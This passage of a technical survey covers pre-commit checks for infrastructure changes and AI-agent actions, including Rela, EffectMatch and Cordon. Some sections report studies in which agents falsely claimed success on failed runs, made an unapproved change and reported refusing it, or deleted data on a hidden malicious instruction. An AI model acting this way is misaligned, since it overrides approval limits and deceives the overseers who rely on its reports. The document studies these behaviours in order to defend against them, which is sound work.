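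DynamoDB's team considered separating urgent changes from routine ones. Howard said that most new DNS plans came from routine changes that could safely take hours, while moving traffic out of a failing zone had to happen quickly. Routine changes could go through a slow lane with strict caps, and urgent ones through a fast lane with looser caps. But staff would rarely use the fast lane, so they might discover during an emergency that it didn't work. In the 2025 outage, the team similarly found that its recovery tools depended on the enactors, which had failed.

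### BigQuery's limit on spending

A system has to check a capacity floor at the moment it removes capacity, because other changes may have used up the spare capacity since the last check. It can enforce a spending limit before a job starts if it can predict the cost. BigQuery, Google Cloud's service for analysing large datasets, does this for customers who pay by the amount of data their queries read.

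Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs* describes two checks. The first is a dry run, which estimates how much data a query will read without running it. In one example the estimate is 10,918 bytes, "assuming the tables are not modified". If a table doubles in size after the estimate, a query that reads all of it will cost twice as much.

The second check is a resource limit attached to the query, called maximum bytes billed. BigQuery again estimates how much data the query will read before running it, and if the estimate exceeds the limit, the query fails at no charge, whereas the user is still charged a fee for an Ethereum transaction that runs out of gas. In Google's example, the limit is 1,000,000 bytes and the error message gives 10,485,760 as the minimum the query needs.

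The estimate is less exact for clustered tables, which BigQuery organises so that a query can skip some of the data. For these tables the estimate is an upper bound, so BigQuery may reject a query that would have stayed within the limit. This protects the budget, but users who see too many false rejections may raise the limit.

Adding `LIMIT 1000` to a query on an unclustered table is not a substitute for the maximum, because BigQuery still reads and charges for the same data. The maximum applies to each query separately, so a script that runs a thousand cheap queries can still produce a large bill. Administrators can limit the total by setting a daily quota for a user or a whole project. Once users reach the quota, they cannot run any more queries that day, even urgent ones.

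## Backbone networks: specifying that nothing else may change

AWS's caps limit how much a change may remove. On a backbone network, which links a company's data centres over long distances, a correct change may reroute thousands of traffic flows, so capping their number does little to ensure that the right ones move. Rela, a tool for checking network changes, lets engineers specify which paths should change and require all others to stay the same. *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of Rela on Alibaba Cloud's global backbone.

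### How a configuration change moves traffic

A router passes each packet of data to a neighbouring router on the way to its destination. Routers exchange information about which destinations they can reach, and each router selects from the available routes using the rules in its configuration. Editing one router's configuration can therefore change which routes other routers select, even if their own configurations stay the same.

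In one case, Alibaba's engineers wanted a bundle of traffic, T1, to stop crossing region B on its way from region A to region D. The old path was A1–B1–B2–B3–D1 and the new one was to be A1–A2–A3–D1, where each label stands for a group of routers. They needed four attempts over three weeks, and checked each attempt in a simulator:

| Attempt | Edit | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow T1's routes on A2, so that A1 would choose the shorter path | T1 did not move. Region B gave its route a high "local preference", a setting that outranks path length |
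| 2 | Raise the preference on A2 and lower it in region B | T1 left B2, but a typo also moved other traffic, T2 |
| 3 | Correct the typo | T2 stayed in place, but T1 still passed through B3 because of an old error in link costs |
| 4 | Revise the change again | T1 took the intended path |

The detour through B3 was already present in the second attempt. The engineers had missed it among all the differences that the typo caused.

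### What a rule about the final state would have to list

The engineers already had a tool that checked planned configurations against rules such as "never block DNS traffic". It could not flag the change to T2, because T2 still reached its destination by another path. A rule about the final state would have caught the change only if someone had already written down the correct path for T2 and for all other traffic that should not move. The backbone has more than 1,000 routers and about a million classes of flows with distinct paths. It has also grown over many years, so an engineer may not know all of its current behaviour.

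The engineers instead compared the old and new networks by hand. A simulator listed every class of flows whose path would change, and the engineers searched the list for missing or unexpected changes. The list could contain tens of thousands of entries, but an experienced engineer could check only tens a day, so they sometimes checked just a sample.

### A specification for moving traffic off a link

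Rela compares the same two networks automatically. Suppose engineers want to shut down the link from router H1 to router L1 and send its traffic through a third router, L2. For traffic in that direction, a specification adapted from one of Xu and colleagues' examples is:

```
spec move := {
  .*   : preserve;
  H1L1 : any(H1L2L1);
  .*   : preserve;
}
spec nochange := { .* : preserve; }
spec change := move >> nochange
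```

The symbol `.*` means any sequence of routers. The first part, `move`, requires traffic on H1–L1 to use H1–L2–L1 instead, with the rest of its path unchanged. The engineer does not need to know where that traffic comes from or goes next. The operator `>>` passes everything that `move` doesn't cover to `nochange`, the frame condition.

Now suppose the engineer makes H1 prefer L2 for too many destinations:

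| Flow | Path before | Path after | Required path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X–H1–L1–Y | X–H1–L2–L1–Y | X–H1–L2–L1–Y | Pass |
| 2 | X–H1–L3–Z | X–H1–L2–L3–Z | X–H1–L3–Z | Fail |

The change would pass a check that the link is empty and that Y and Z are still reachable, but Rela rejects it because flow 2 has moved.

The specification above also leaves out traffic from L1 to H1, which has to move before the link can close. If the engineer forgot to add it, Rela would report its move as an unexpected change. Forgetting an intended change therefore causes a false alarm, which is much safer than a missed side effect.

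### Comparing the networks as automata

Rela treats a path as a string of router names and a set of paths as a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states and labelled arrows that accepts certain strings and rejects all others. The check has four steps:

1. A simulator computes the old and new paths of flows that crossed the network in the last hour, and groups flows that behave alike.
2. For each group, Rela builds one automaton for the old paths and one for the new paths.
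3. Rela compiles the specification into two transducers, which are automata that read one string and write another. One rewrites the old paths and the other rewrites the new paths.
4. Rela tests whether the two rewritten automata accept exactly the same strings.

In symbols, the test is

old ▷ R_pre = new ▷ R_post,

where ▷ means "rewritten by". For flow 1, R_pre replaces H1–L1 with the symbol #, and R_post replaces H1–L2–L1 with the same symbol. Both sides become X–#–Y, so the flow passes. If `any` permitted several detours, R_post would replace each of them with #, and it would not matter which one the network chose. Flow 2 matches nothing in `move`, so its paths stay as they are and the two sides differ. Rela then reports which expected path is missing and which unexpected path has appeared.

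Using automata also avoids listing every path. One flow on Alibaba's backbone had about 100 million possible paths because of parallel links, and Rela could represent them as a graph with 38 points and about 50,000 connections.

### How short the specifications were

Xu and colleagues wrote specifications for all the high-risk changes that Alibaba's technical committee reviewed between June 2023 and January 2024. There were tens of these changes (the exact number is confidential). Xu and colleagues measured the length of each specification by counting lines of the form `zone : modifier`, of which the example above has four. Fewer than ten such lines were enough for 93% of the changes.

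Half the changes needed only one rule, `.* : preserve`, because engineers did not intend them to move any traffic. When engineers upgrade a router's firmware, for instance, they may have to rewrite its configuration in a new syntax without altering any path. Some of these changes would have moved traffic anyway and could have caused an outage.

These figures somewhat overstate how practical precise specifications are. The researchers wrote the specifications themselves, from the engineers' change tickets, and their count leaves out any additions needed to permit harmless side effects. They needed such additions when they ran Rela on the first attempt to move T1. Rela reported 15 failures to move T1 and 17 unexpected changes elsewhere. All 17 came from simulator problems or harmless side effects, so the researchers extended the specification to allow them. On the second attempt, Rela reported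 15 problems with T1 and 24 with other traffic. This exposed both remaining errors at once and made the third attempt unnecessary.

Rela could fully express the intended path changes in 97% of cases. The rest involved counting paths. For example, a router's hardware may support at most 128 equally good paths for a flow, and Rela could not express that limit. About a quarter of the changes were also meant to do things unrelated to paths, such as adding tags to routes, which Rela does not cover.

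On a computer with 96 processor cores, Rela took 93 seconds to check that nothing had changed. It checked 80% of the changes in less than 20 minutes each, and the slowest took 150 minutes. Simulating the two networks beforehand took another 140 minutes. The researchers did not have the historical network states, so they timed every specification on one recent snapshot, and the timings don't show how many faulty changes Rela would have caught.

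### When an operator left out the last line

Alibaba has since made Rela part of Hoyan, the system that checks planned changes to its backbone. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an operator specified the intended changes correctly but forgot to add that other routes must not change. Hoyan verified the specification, the change altered other routes, and the engineers had to roll it back. Alibaba now adds this requirement by default, much as Stacks uses Deny mode unless the user chooses otherwise.

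In another case, an operator wanted to send traffic for certain IPv6 addresses through a different internet provider. Hoyan confirmed that this traffic would move, but also predicted that the links to the new provider would be overloaded. The operator then added a requirement that all other routes stay the same, and Hoyan found that other IPv6 traffic would move too. The operator had typed `ip-prefix` instead of `ipv6-prefix`, which on that vendor's routers let every IPv6 address through the filter. The operator fixed the command before making the change.

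Hoyan also has a second language, RCL, for changes to the routes themselves. To set the local preference of one block of addresses to 300 and leave all other routes alone, an operator writes:

```
prefix = 10.0.0.0/24 ⇒ POST ▷ distVals(localPref) = {300}
prefix ≠ 10.0.0.0/24 ⇒ PRE = POST
```

The first line requires 300 to be the only preference value for that block after the change. The second requires all other routes to stay the same. Yuan and colleagues measured 50 real specifications written by operators. More than 90% had fewer than 15 operations, counted as internal nodes of the syntax tree. This is better evidence than the Rela results that practitioners can write short specifications, although the two measures of length are not comparable.

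Misconfiguration once caused 56% of Alibaba's network incidents and now causes 5%. Hoyan has been in use since 2018 and checks many other properties, so Rela and RCL can account for only part of the drop.

### Later systems

Rela describes a path only as a list of locations, so it cannot express changes to packets. *Network Change Validation with Relational NetKAT* (Xu, Kincaid and colleagues, 2026) adds this ability. Engineers can require, for instance, that packets are encrypted at two routers but otherwise follow the same paths as before. The new tool also checks all possible packets in its model, whereas Rela checks specific ones. In three tests on Alibaba's data, it was 47 to 64 times slower than Rela but took less than 0.4 seconds on average for each group of flows.

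AI agents have begun to use similar checks. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026), agents that repair router configurations have one tool to test for new faults and another to undo their patches. In *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026), agents also plan the tests from a written description of the change. The agents then compare the old and new networks in a digital copy, and a person makes the final decision. Aether detected every error in a set of invented changes and past incidents at a large internet provider. However, it tailors its tests to each change, so an agent could leave out the requirement that nothing else changes, as Alibaba's operator did.

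### The gap between the model and the network

All these checks happen before deployment, so they test only a predicted outcome. If the simulator mispredicts what a router will do, Rela may approve a harmful change. Rela also checks only flows from the last hour, so it could miss damage to a weekly backup.

Yuan and colleagues describe a simulator error in which Hoyan predicted that a router would split traffic between two equally good paths. The real router used only one, because its vendor, unlike others, treated the routing metric for certain destinations as zero. Over six months, Alibaba's engineers traced a range of such inaccuracies, and more than half came from problems in the monitoring data, such as missing routes or an out-of-date map of the network.

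A more faithful copy takes more resources to run. Auge and colleagues rate mathematical models as low to medium in fidelity but able to handle large networks. Emulation, which can run vendors' own router software on virtual machines, is more faithful but needs far more computing power. Physical replicas are the most faithful, but engineers can build them only for small parts of a network.

To check execution, engineers have to compare the intended result with the real network after the change, because simulating the new configuration again would only repeat the prediction. Alibaba's operators compare Hoyan's results with the live state of their newest network to find faults in vendors' hardware and software. On ten servers, Hoyan can simulate the routes in 6.6 minutes and the traffic in 3.6 minutes, which leaves time to roll back a bad change before it does more damage. But the live data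 is incomplete. Alibaba's monitoring may collect only the best route to each destination, and the company forbids listing every route on a live router because there are so many. Hoyan's daily accuracy checks therefore query the routers directly only about selected destinations.

Even a complete comparison of paths would leave some failures undetected. Flow 1 could take the required detour and still overload the link from H1 to L2. Hoyan checks for overload separately, but this check relies on recorded traffic, so it cannot account for a sudden surge. A router with faulty hardware could also drop packets while its routing table looks correct.

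Finally, comparing the network before and after a change does not cover the time in between. Suppose H1 starts sending traffic to L2 before L2 has its new configuration, and L2 sends it back to H1. Packets will circle between them until L2 is updated, although both the old and new networks are correct. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) therefore argues that invariants should hold at every stage of a rollout. Yuan and colleagues plan to extend Hoyan to check changes in progress.

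## EffectMatch: comparing an agent's database writes with the approved changes

Alibaba's engineers check a prediction because they can't try out a routing change on the live network without affecting traffic. Database changes can be tried out inside an open transaction before they are committed. EffectMatch, built by Zhang and colleagues, uses this to check an AI agent's writes. Before the agent acts, the application specifies the exact changes it will accept. EffectMatch commits the agent's work only if the actual changes match.

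### Invoice 4711

In the main example, the application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent sends the right command and the database reports success, but a trigger has also added an unapproved row to the notifications table.

The command itself does not show this. According to PostgreSQL's *Overview of Trigger Behavior*, a trigger can write to other tables, and those writes can set off further triggers, with no direct limit on the number of levels.

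The same task can fail in two other ways. The approval may go stale, for instance if the vendor is added to a blocklist. Or a remote payment service may accept the request but its reply may get lost, so an agent that retries may pay twice. Zhang and colleagues address all three problems with one rule, the Effect Commit Contract. Later steps may rely on a change only if its approval was current, its complete outcome matched the approval, and a saved record confirms this.

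### Approved and observed outcomes

The approved outcome A and the observed outcome E are multisets, which are sets that count repeated items. Inserting two identical notifications therefore differs from inserting one. For the invoice:

A = {invoice 4711 status: pending → paid}

E = {invoice 4711 status: pending → paid, insert notification for 4711}

Anything missing from A must stay as it was, so A also acts as a frame condition.

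The developers fix a "profile" in advance, which determines what counts as one item. A coarse profile records only the operation, the table and the number of writes. This is enough to reveal the notification, but not to distinguish two imports of 200 customers that differ in one customer's name. A finer profile also records the values. The profile can compare either individual writes or net changes. If a trigger changed a price and then changed it back, comparing writes would show two extra items, while comparing net changes would show none.

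A match means little if E is incomplete. A checker that ignored the notifications table would find E equal to A. E is complete if it contains every change that this execution made within the observation boundary, which is the part of the world whose changes the checker can see. E must also keep the values and counts that the profile requires, and the checker must be able to attribute every item to this execution. There are three possible verdicts:

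| Verdict | Condition | Before commit | If the effect has already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | E is complete and E = A | Commit | Later steps may run |
| Diverged | E is complete and E ≠ A | Roll back | Later steps stop |
| Indeterminate | The checker cannot establish that E is complete | Roll back | Later steps stop |

Missing evidence therefore never counts as evidence that nothing happened. *Matoi* (2026) describes a system with a similar rule. The system authorises actions by estimating the most they could do, and if the program that makes the estimate returns no answer, the action goes to review.

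### From approval to commit

For a database, EffectMatch works as follows:

1. The application writes A. A signed approval ties A to its source, the current version of the task's state, an expiry time and one particular execution.
2. EffectMatch checks that the approval is current and marks it as used. Nobody can use it again, even if the program crashes a moment later.
3. EffectMatch examines the live configuration for every route by which the command could cause a lasting effect. It must be able to observe or block each one. If it can't classify a route, the command does not run.
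4. EffectMatch locks and reads the relevant tables, then runs the command in an open transaction. Its own triggers record each write, including writes by other triggers. Some triggers normally wait until the end of the transaction, so EffectMatch forces them to run early.
5. EffectMatch builds E from these records and compares it with A. For the more detailed comparisons, it also compares the tables before and after the command.
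6. If E equals A, EffectMatch issues a permit for that particular result, checks the configuration again and commits the same transaction. Otherwise it rolls the transaction back.
7. EffectMatch saves the decision in a journal. A later step must find an exact, completed result there before it runs, even after a restart.

The comparison in step 5 finds the extra notification for invoice 4711. A trigger runs in the same transaction as the command that fired it, so rolling back removes both writes and returns the invoice to pending. The agent may still have the success message from step 4, but the journal prevents any step that depends on the payment from running.

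Rollback can leave a gap in a sequence, a counter often used for row identifiers. Crunchy Data's *Sequence Manipulation Functions* explains that PostgreSQL does not reuse a sequence number when the transaction that took it fails. If the cancelled notification had number 901, the next one would get 902. Zhang and colleagues exclude such gaps from their claim that a rejected change leaves no rows behind.

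Tying an approval to a version of the task's state can also cancel the approval needlessly if the version covers too much. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) suggests a narrower rule, in which each proposal lists the facts it depends on and goes out of date only when one of them changes. For the invoice, the list would include the vendor's blocklist status but not another customer's order. This avoids needless rejections, but a fact missing from the list could change without anyone noticing.

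### A database prepared for checking

The check in step 3 requires a restricted PostgreSQL set-up. Administrators register the tables, triggers and functions in advance, and the agent's commands run under an account with limited rights. In the three database tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested, EffectMatch monitored 11 to 13 tables, including some that the task did not need to change. Monitoring only the tables named in A would have missed the notification.

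EffectMatch does not start if the account can reach an unregistered function, an unsupported extension, another database or PostgreSQL's channel for sending signals to other programs. Restrictions outside the database have to block network access. Administrators also have to keep permissions and function code stable while the command runs, because the second configuration check catches only changes that are visible when it runs.

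The researchers tried 21 configurations five times each. EffectMatch gave the right answer in all 105 runs, accepting 40 and refusing 65. They then ran 100 trials with real transactions, including some in which the account gained access to the host computer after the first check. All 100 ended as they should. The researchers say these tests cover five representative classes of route, but not everything PostgreSQL, its extensions or the operating system can do.

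The restrictions also exclude useful work. The researchers implemented only 3 of the 21 tasks in the database benchmark they used. Ten others would need more support, such as for setting up tables or ordering steps. Another five require the agent to create functions, triggers or permission policies, which would change the configuration that EffectMatch is supposed to keep fixed.

The checks take little time. For an operation with five changes, checking the configuration twice raised the median time from 13.3 to 29.1 milliseconds. The locks may matter more on a busy system, because other programs cannot change the registered tables until EffectMatch commits or rolls back.

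### Why the agent may not approve or observe

EffectMatch keeps the party that approves a change separate from the party that makes it and the party that observes it. If the agent could derive the approved changes, A, from its own command, an agent that cancelled the wrong order would list that order as approved, and the comparison would pass. The agent at DataTalks.Club accidentally had a similar power because replacing Terraform's state file also replaced the list of things to delete.

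The agent's own account of E would be a poor substitute for database records, even if the agent did not intend to deceive. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined failed runs in two public benchmarks. In airline and retail customer service, agents using models that included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failed runs. The coding agents used older models such as GPT-4o, and those that explicitly reported success or failure claimed success in 75.8% of their failed runs. In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was only 3%. This suggests that independent checking helps, although the telecom tasks may have differed in other ways.

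An agent's report is also unreliable when the agent does damage. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave agents a task that included a change a committee had to approve but had not. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the change and reported that it had refused. Other model families mostly made the change openly. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested small open-weight models on nine data systems. In at least a fifth of the trials where an agent did damage, it left no usable report, usually because it ran out of turns first. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write missed or denied the damaging change.

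Clearer requirements improve the agent's actions more than its reports. In an experiment in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), agents broke the requirements in 23 of 56 trials with the original prompt, and in 8 of 56 when the prompt also stated the exact condition and deadline. Of the trials where they broke the requirements, agents reported all 23 with the original prompt as complete, and 6 of the 8 with the clearer prompt.

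Sometimes the agent has no way of knowing that something went wrong. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated a failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a well-formed wrong value. The invoice case is even harder to detect because the database's reply is correct but omits the notification.

A second model that reads the transcript has much the same difficulty. Advani asked five models to judge whether customer-service agents had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, largely because confident closing messages misled them. Newer models may judge better, but they still can't detect a write that the transcript doesn't mention.

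### Exact match or upper bound

Requiring E to equal A serves as both the frame condition and the postcondition in the acceptance rule, because it rejects extra, missing and altered changes.

In one of the test tasks, a customer wants to cancel whatever can still be cancelled in an order. The phone has arrived, but its case has not shipped. A contains four changes:

| Field | Before | Approved |
|---|---|---|
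| Order status | Partially delivered | Partially cancelled |
| Phone case status | Confirmed | Cancelled |
| Phone case refund | None | 35 |
| Refund method | None | Split, as in the original payment |

When the researchers raised the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected the result even though the right item had been cancelled.

Checking only the goal can miss damage elsewhere. In Khurdi's committee task, three models caused damage in 20 runs. The benchmark's own checks counted 18 of these as successes because the agents had left the change's status alone and altered other fields, such as its description. Zhang and colleagues saw the same problem in a phone simulator, where all 12 runs passed the benchmark's goal checks despite an unrequested reminder.

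Exact matching can also reject harmless differences. A new row may get a different identifier or timestamp each time the task runs. Khurdi's checker, which also compares databases before and after a task, ignores timestamps. Khurdi warns that an overly narrow list of permitted changes "fabricates damage". In their shopping tests, Zhang and colleagues let new cart items have different identifiers and ignored the order of the items. One correct run differed from the approved result only in these ways.

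A more serious difficulty is that someone must know the exact result in advance. The researchers wrote separate calculations for their test tasks and used only requests with one acceptable result. An application that can already calculate the refund and every new status could often make the change itself, leaving the agent little to do beyond interpreting the request. If a user asked for any hotel near the station under €150, many bookings would be acceptable. EffectMatch could handle this if the agent proposed one hotel and the user approved it, but the user would then have to make another decision.

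An upper bound allows more freedom than an exact match. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* presents EffectGuard, which predicts an action's effects, asks a person to approve them, and checks again just before execution that the effects are no broader than those approved. Suppose a user approves an email to a mailing list with five members. If one member leaves before the agent sends it, EffectGuard still allows the email to the other four, while an exact match would reject it. If a sixth joins, EffectGuard stops the email, as an exact match would.

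In a test on 1,377 actions proposed by language models, approving the call or its arguments let through unsafe, broader effects in 7.8% of cases. EffectGuard let none through and blocked no harmless cases. Requiring the whole state to stay the same also prevented the unsafe effects, but blocked harmless actions too. But EffectGuard checks the effects predicted by a dry run, so it depends on the dry run revealing every effect.

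*Matoi* estimates the most an action could do and compares that with what the policy permits. The paper points out that such an estimate can be correct but useless. For example, "this command might change anything" is never wrong, but it would lead the system to refuse almost everything.

An exact match seems worth the effort for refunds and invoices, where there is only one right result and the application can calculate it. An upper bound is more practical for open-ended tasks, but it also needs a postcondition, because an email that reaches nobody still stays within the bound.

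### How the faults were chosen

In the main experiments, the researchers replayed fixed commands and introduced faults themselves, rather than waiting for agents to make mistakes. In the three database tasks, extra triggers added a write to a table of music genres, removed a requested row or altered a value, while the submitted command stayed the same. In the business tasks, which covered shopping, customer support and travel in a simulator, the researchers left out or repeated the first write. In 12 of these tasks, they also added 1 to an amount, such as a refund, or changed an account's email address. EffectMatch received the resulting state but no information about the fault.

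The researchers compared EffectMatch with direct execution and one other method for each group of tasks. For the database tasks, the other method was AgentSpec, which applies rules to an agent's commands. For the business tasks, it was a workflow that discards all changes if any tool reports an error.

| Test | Wrong results | Accepted by direct execution | Accepted by the other method | Accepted by EffectMatch |
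|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 database tasks | 27 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 12 business tasks | 117 | 117 | 117 | 0 |
| 206 business tasks, write left out | 354 | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| 206 business tasks, write repeated | 138 | 138 | 138 | 0 |

The 12 business tasks with four faults each gave 48 combinations. One of the faults, a repeated write, changed the final state in only 3 tasks, so 39 combinations had a wrong result. Running each of these three times gave 117 runs with a wrong result. EffectMatch accepted all 27 runs in which the repeated write was harmless, whereas the workflow that reacts to errors rejected 12 of them. EffectMatch also accepted all 618 fault-free runs of the 206 tasks. The workflow ended in the correct state in only 597 of those, because it discarded some results after errors the runs had already recovered from.

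The 12 tasks provide better evidence than the 206 because the researchers worked out A from the customer's request, the initial data and the business rules before running anything. For the 206, they saved the result of one fault-free run and used it both as A and as the standard for counting errors. The zeros for the 206 therefore mainly confirm that the comparison works when someone supplies the right answer. The repeated runs also replayed the same commands, so 39 better reflects the variety of faults than 117.

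AgentSpec was unlikely to catch the extra write in this test because its rule examined only the submitted SQL. When the extra write appeared in the command itself, AgentSpec rejected all nine runs. Ordinary permissions have a similar limit. When Kaya and colleagues restricted agents to the rights that database vendors recommend, the agents could still delete rows. On four systems, between a third and slightly over half of the remaining loss of original data came from deletions requested by a malicious instruction hidden in the data. If A contained no deletions, EffectMatch would reject these deletions even though the account had permission to make them.

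Another experiment shows why reading the request more carefully is not enough. It used 38 pairs of tasks, each with one harmless task and one with a harmful hidden effect, and the two looked identical before execution. GPT-5.6 Sol approved 8 pairs and withheld approval from 30. Since it had the same information about both tasks in a pair, it would have approved 8 harmful tasks along with the 8 harmless ones. Checking the result could accept all 38 harmless tasks and reject all 38 harmful ones.

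Other methods can also catch a hidden database write. In a further test, a workflow that used the database's ordinary audit records rejected the write in all 20 runs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that any check inside the transaction could do the same if it had the same A and a complete E. EffectMatch adds control over which approval applies and what happens after the verdict.

### Removing one check at a time

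The researchers tested these additions by removing six parts of EffectMatch, one at a time. They designed a fault for each part and ran it 20 times with the full system and 20 times without that part.

| Part removed | Fault | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete observation | E leaves out an extra write | The extra write became permanent |
| Check on the approval's source | An untrusted source supplies A | EffectMatch accepted the approval |
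| Single use | Someone reuses an approval | An external action happened twice |
| Saved decision | The record of a mismatch disappears | A dependent step ran |
| Permit for one particular result | After EffectMatch checks an invoice marked "paid", someone substitutes one marked "cancelled" | The cancelled invoice became permanent |
| Final configuration check | The account gains a permission after the first check | EffectMatch committed under the new permissions |

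The full system stopped all 20 runs of each fault, and the reduced system failed in all 20. With the comparison removed, all 27 wrong database results and all 117 wrong business results went through. Because each fault targeted one part, the results show that every part has a purpose but not how often anyone would need it. In the last case, the committed data was correct, and the only failure was that EffectMatch could no longer guarantee its observation boundary.

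### Interrupted workflows and live agents

Another 80 cases tested how a problem affects the rest of a plan. The plans had four shapes: a single chain, one step leading to several, several leading to one, and a mixture. The researchers combined each shape with four kinds of disruption and ran five instances of each combination. If an obstacle was known at the start, nothing ran. If a step failed midway, completed steps kept their results, while the failed step and everything that depended on it stopped. EffectMatch also rejected changed plans and old or reused approvals. In all 80 cases, the information passed to later work matched the saved state.

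EffectMatch saves the business data before it records its decision in the journal, so a crash between the two steps leaves saved data with no journal entry. The researchers stopped the program at that point in 90 runs. The data was correct every time, but later steps could not start without the entry. This is the safe way to fail, though someone still has to work out what happened before work can resume.

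The researchers then let real agents choose their own commands. They gave six business tasks to three agents, two based on DeepSeek models and one on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Each agent did each task three times with EffectMatch and three times without it, for a total of 108 runs. EffectMatch kept all of a task's changes in a private copy until the task ended, as Cordon does.

Every agent produced the correct result in every run. However, EffectMatch at first saved only 51 of 54 results, because in three runs one of the DeepSeek agents did not declare the task finished. The researchers made the final check automatic and repeated those three runs successfully.

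These runs show that EffectMatch can work with different agents without interfering with their work, but they contained no mistakes for it to catch. The check is still useful because an agent may cause damage on only some runs of a task. In Khurdi's experiments, no task caused damage on every run. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on only one of 20 tasks, in 5 of 32 attempts at that task. A single test of it would have missed the problem 84% of the time, so Khurdi argues for checking each run when it is about to commit.

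### Remote services

EffectMatch can reject a change harmlessly only if it controls the commit. Many outside services act as soon as they receive a request. If EffectMatch controls the only credentials for such a service, it can write the request itself from A, so the agent cannot add an extra field. The service must also recognise repeated requests, so that a duplicate has no further effect. EffectMatch then reads back the result, but the service may still have done something unexpected.

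When EffectMatch has less control over a service, it can only limit the requests that pass through it and examine the available evidence afterwards. When a test service produced an unapproved effect, EffectMatch detected it in all 20 runs and stopped the dependent step, but the effect remained. Reversing it would be a new change that needs its own approval. If a payment service's reply is lost, EffectMatch also stops and does not resend the payment, but whether the money has moved remains unknown.

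The researchers also tested eight kinds of edit to issues on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. After each edit, EffectMatch reread the issue's title, body, status, labels and assignees. It allowed work to continue in all 40 runs where these fields matched. It stopped all 40 in which the researchers had separately changed the title, and all 40 in which it could not read the issue. But it could not identify who had changed the title, and it would not have detected a change outside those fields.

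## Cordon: holding an agent's effects until the whole task is checked

EffectMatch, from Zhang and colleagues, checks a single database operation. An agent can also do harm through several steps that would each pass a separate check. *Cordon*, a June 2026 paper by Zheng Chen and colleagues, describes a system of the same name that holds an agent's file changes and outgoing messages until the end of a task, then checks them together.

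### A leak made of permitted steps

In the paper's main example, a company asks an agent to diagnose an outage. The agent reads application logs, runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix the problem, and prepares a message for the on-call team's Slack channel. The logs also contain an API key, a secret code that gives programs access to a service. The agent needs to read the logs, and the team expects a message. But the summary comes from text that contains the key, so posting it could reveal the key to everyone in the channel.

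A filter on outgoing messages would probably catch the key if the summary quoted it in full, but not if the agent had encoded or shortened it. If the message contains `7f3a`, for example, a filter that reads only the message cannot tell whether this is the end of the key or a harmless build number. Chen and colleagues formalize the problem by writing π_M(H) for the part of an agent's history H that a check M can see. If π_M(H) = π_M(H′) for a harmful history H and a harmless history H′, the check cannot reliably block one and allow the other. To tell them apart, the check needs information about where the text came from.

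### From tool call to commit

Cordon intercepts each tool call just before it runs and groups all the calls for one task into a transaction. In the outage example, it works as follows:

1. The agent reads the logs. Cordon gives the result an identifier and marks it as containing a secret.
2. The agent summarises the logs. Cordon adds an arrow from the logs to the summary in its lineage graph, which records which results the agent derived from which.
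3. The agent writes the note. Cordon saves it in the shadow state, a private version of the agent's files. The agent can read the note back, but the real folder has not changed.
4. The agent tries to send the Slack message. Cordon places it in an outbox, along with its destination and its origins in the graph.
5. Cordon examines the graph, the shadow state, the outbox and the agent's permissions together. It finds the path logs → summary → message and blocks the task unless the channel may receive the secret.
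6. If the check passes, Cordon copies the note to the real folder and sends the message. If it fails, Cordon discards both. If an action needs approval, Cordon holds it for a person to decide.

Commands can change files that they don't name, so Cordon runs each one in a copy of the working folder. It first adds any earlier changes from the shadow state to the copy, and it blocks network access by default. It then lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted. Caper does much the same for single commands. To save time, Cordon's snapshots leave out some folders that change often, including `.git`, which holds a project's history, so they would not show what a command did there.

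### The commit rule

The paper gives this rule for a transaction T:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

E is the set of outgoing actions, W the local writes and D the local deletions. In words, a task may commit only if it is valid under the current constraints, all its outgoing actions are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo all the task's local changes.

The constraints C_t are the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time t, when Cordon makes the decision, so Cordon doesn't rely on an outdated permission check. If an administrator withdraws the agent's access to the Slack channel during the task, the message fails the check even though the agent was allowed to send it when it wrote the message.

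A valid task must satisfy nine invariants. One forbids any path in the graph from a secret to an unauthorised destination. Another stops untrusted input, such as a web page, from justifying a sensitive local change unless the constraints allow it. A third limits each human approval to one action, one destination and a set period.

None of the nine requires the agent to have done what the user asked. If the agent sent the team a wrong diagnosis that contained no secrets, Cordon could release the message. EffectMatch's exact comparison would help only if someone already knew the right diagnosis.

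### Working out what came from what

The rule on secrets is only as reliable as the lineage graph. Software can follow a value from one variable to the next in an ordinary program, but a language model reads its whole context at once, and its output doesn't show which parts the model used.

The cautious solution is to treat every output as derived from every input. This misses nothing, but once an agent has read one secret, everything it writes afterwards counts as secret. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion" and notes that it defeats the purpose of tracking. In the outage example, Cordon would have to block even a message saying the service is back.

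A more selective method has to guess which inputs mattered. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much it uses each part of its input. In model calls taken from 2,103 families of open-source projects, 12–14% of the inputs did not reach the output. On an agent under attack, the method removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed 3.9% of real connections. A policy against acting on untrusted data stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack. That is a good result, but a 3.9% miss rate may still be too high for an API key, since a single leak is enough to compromise it.

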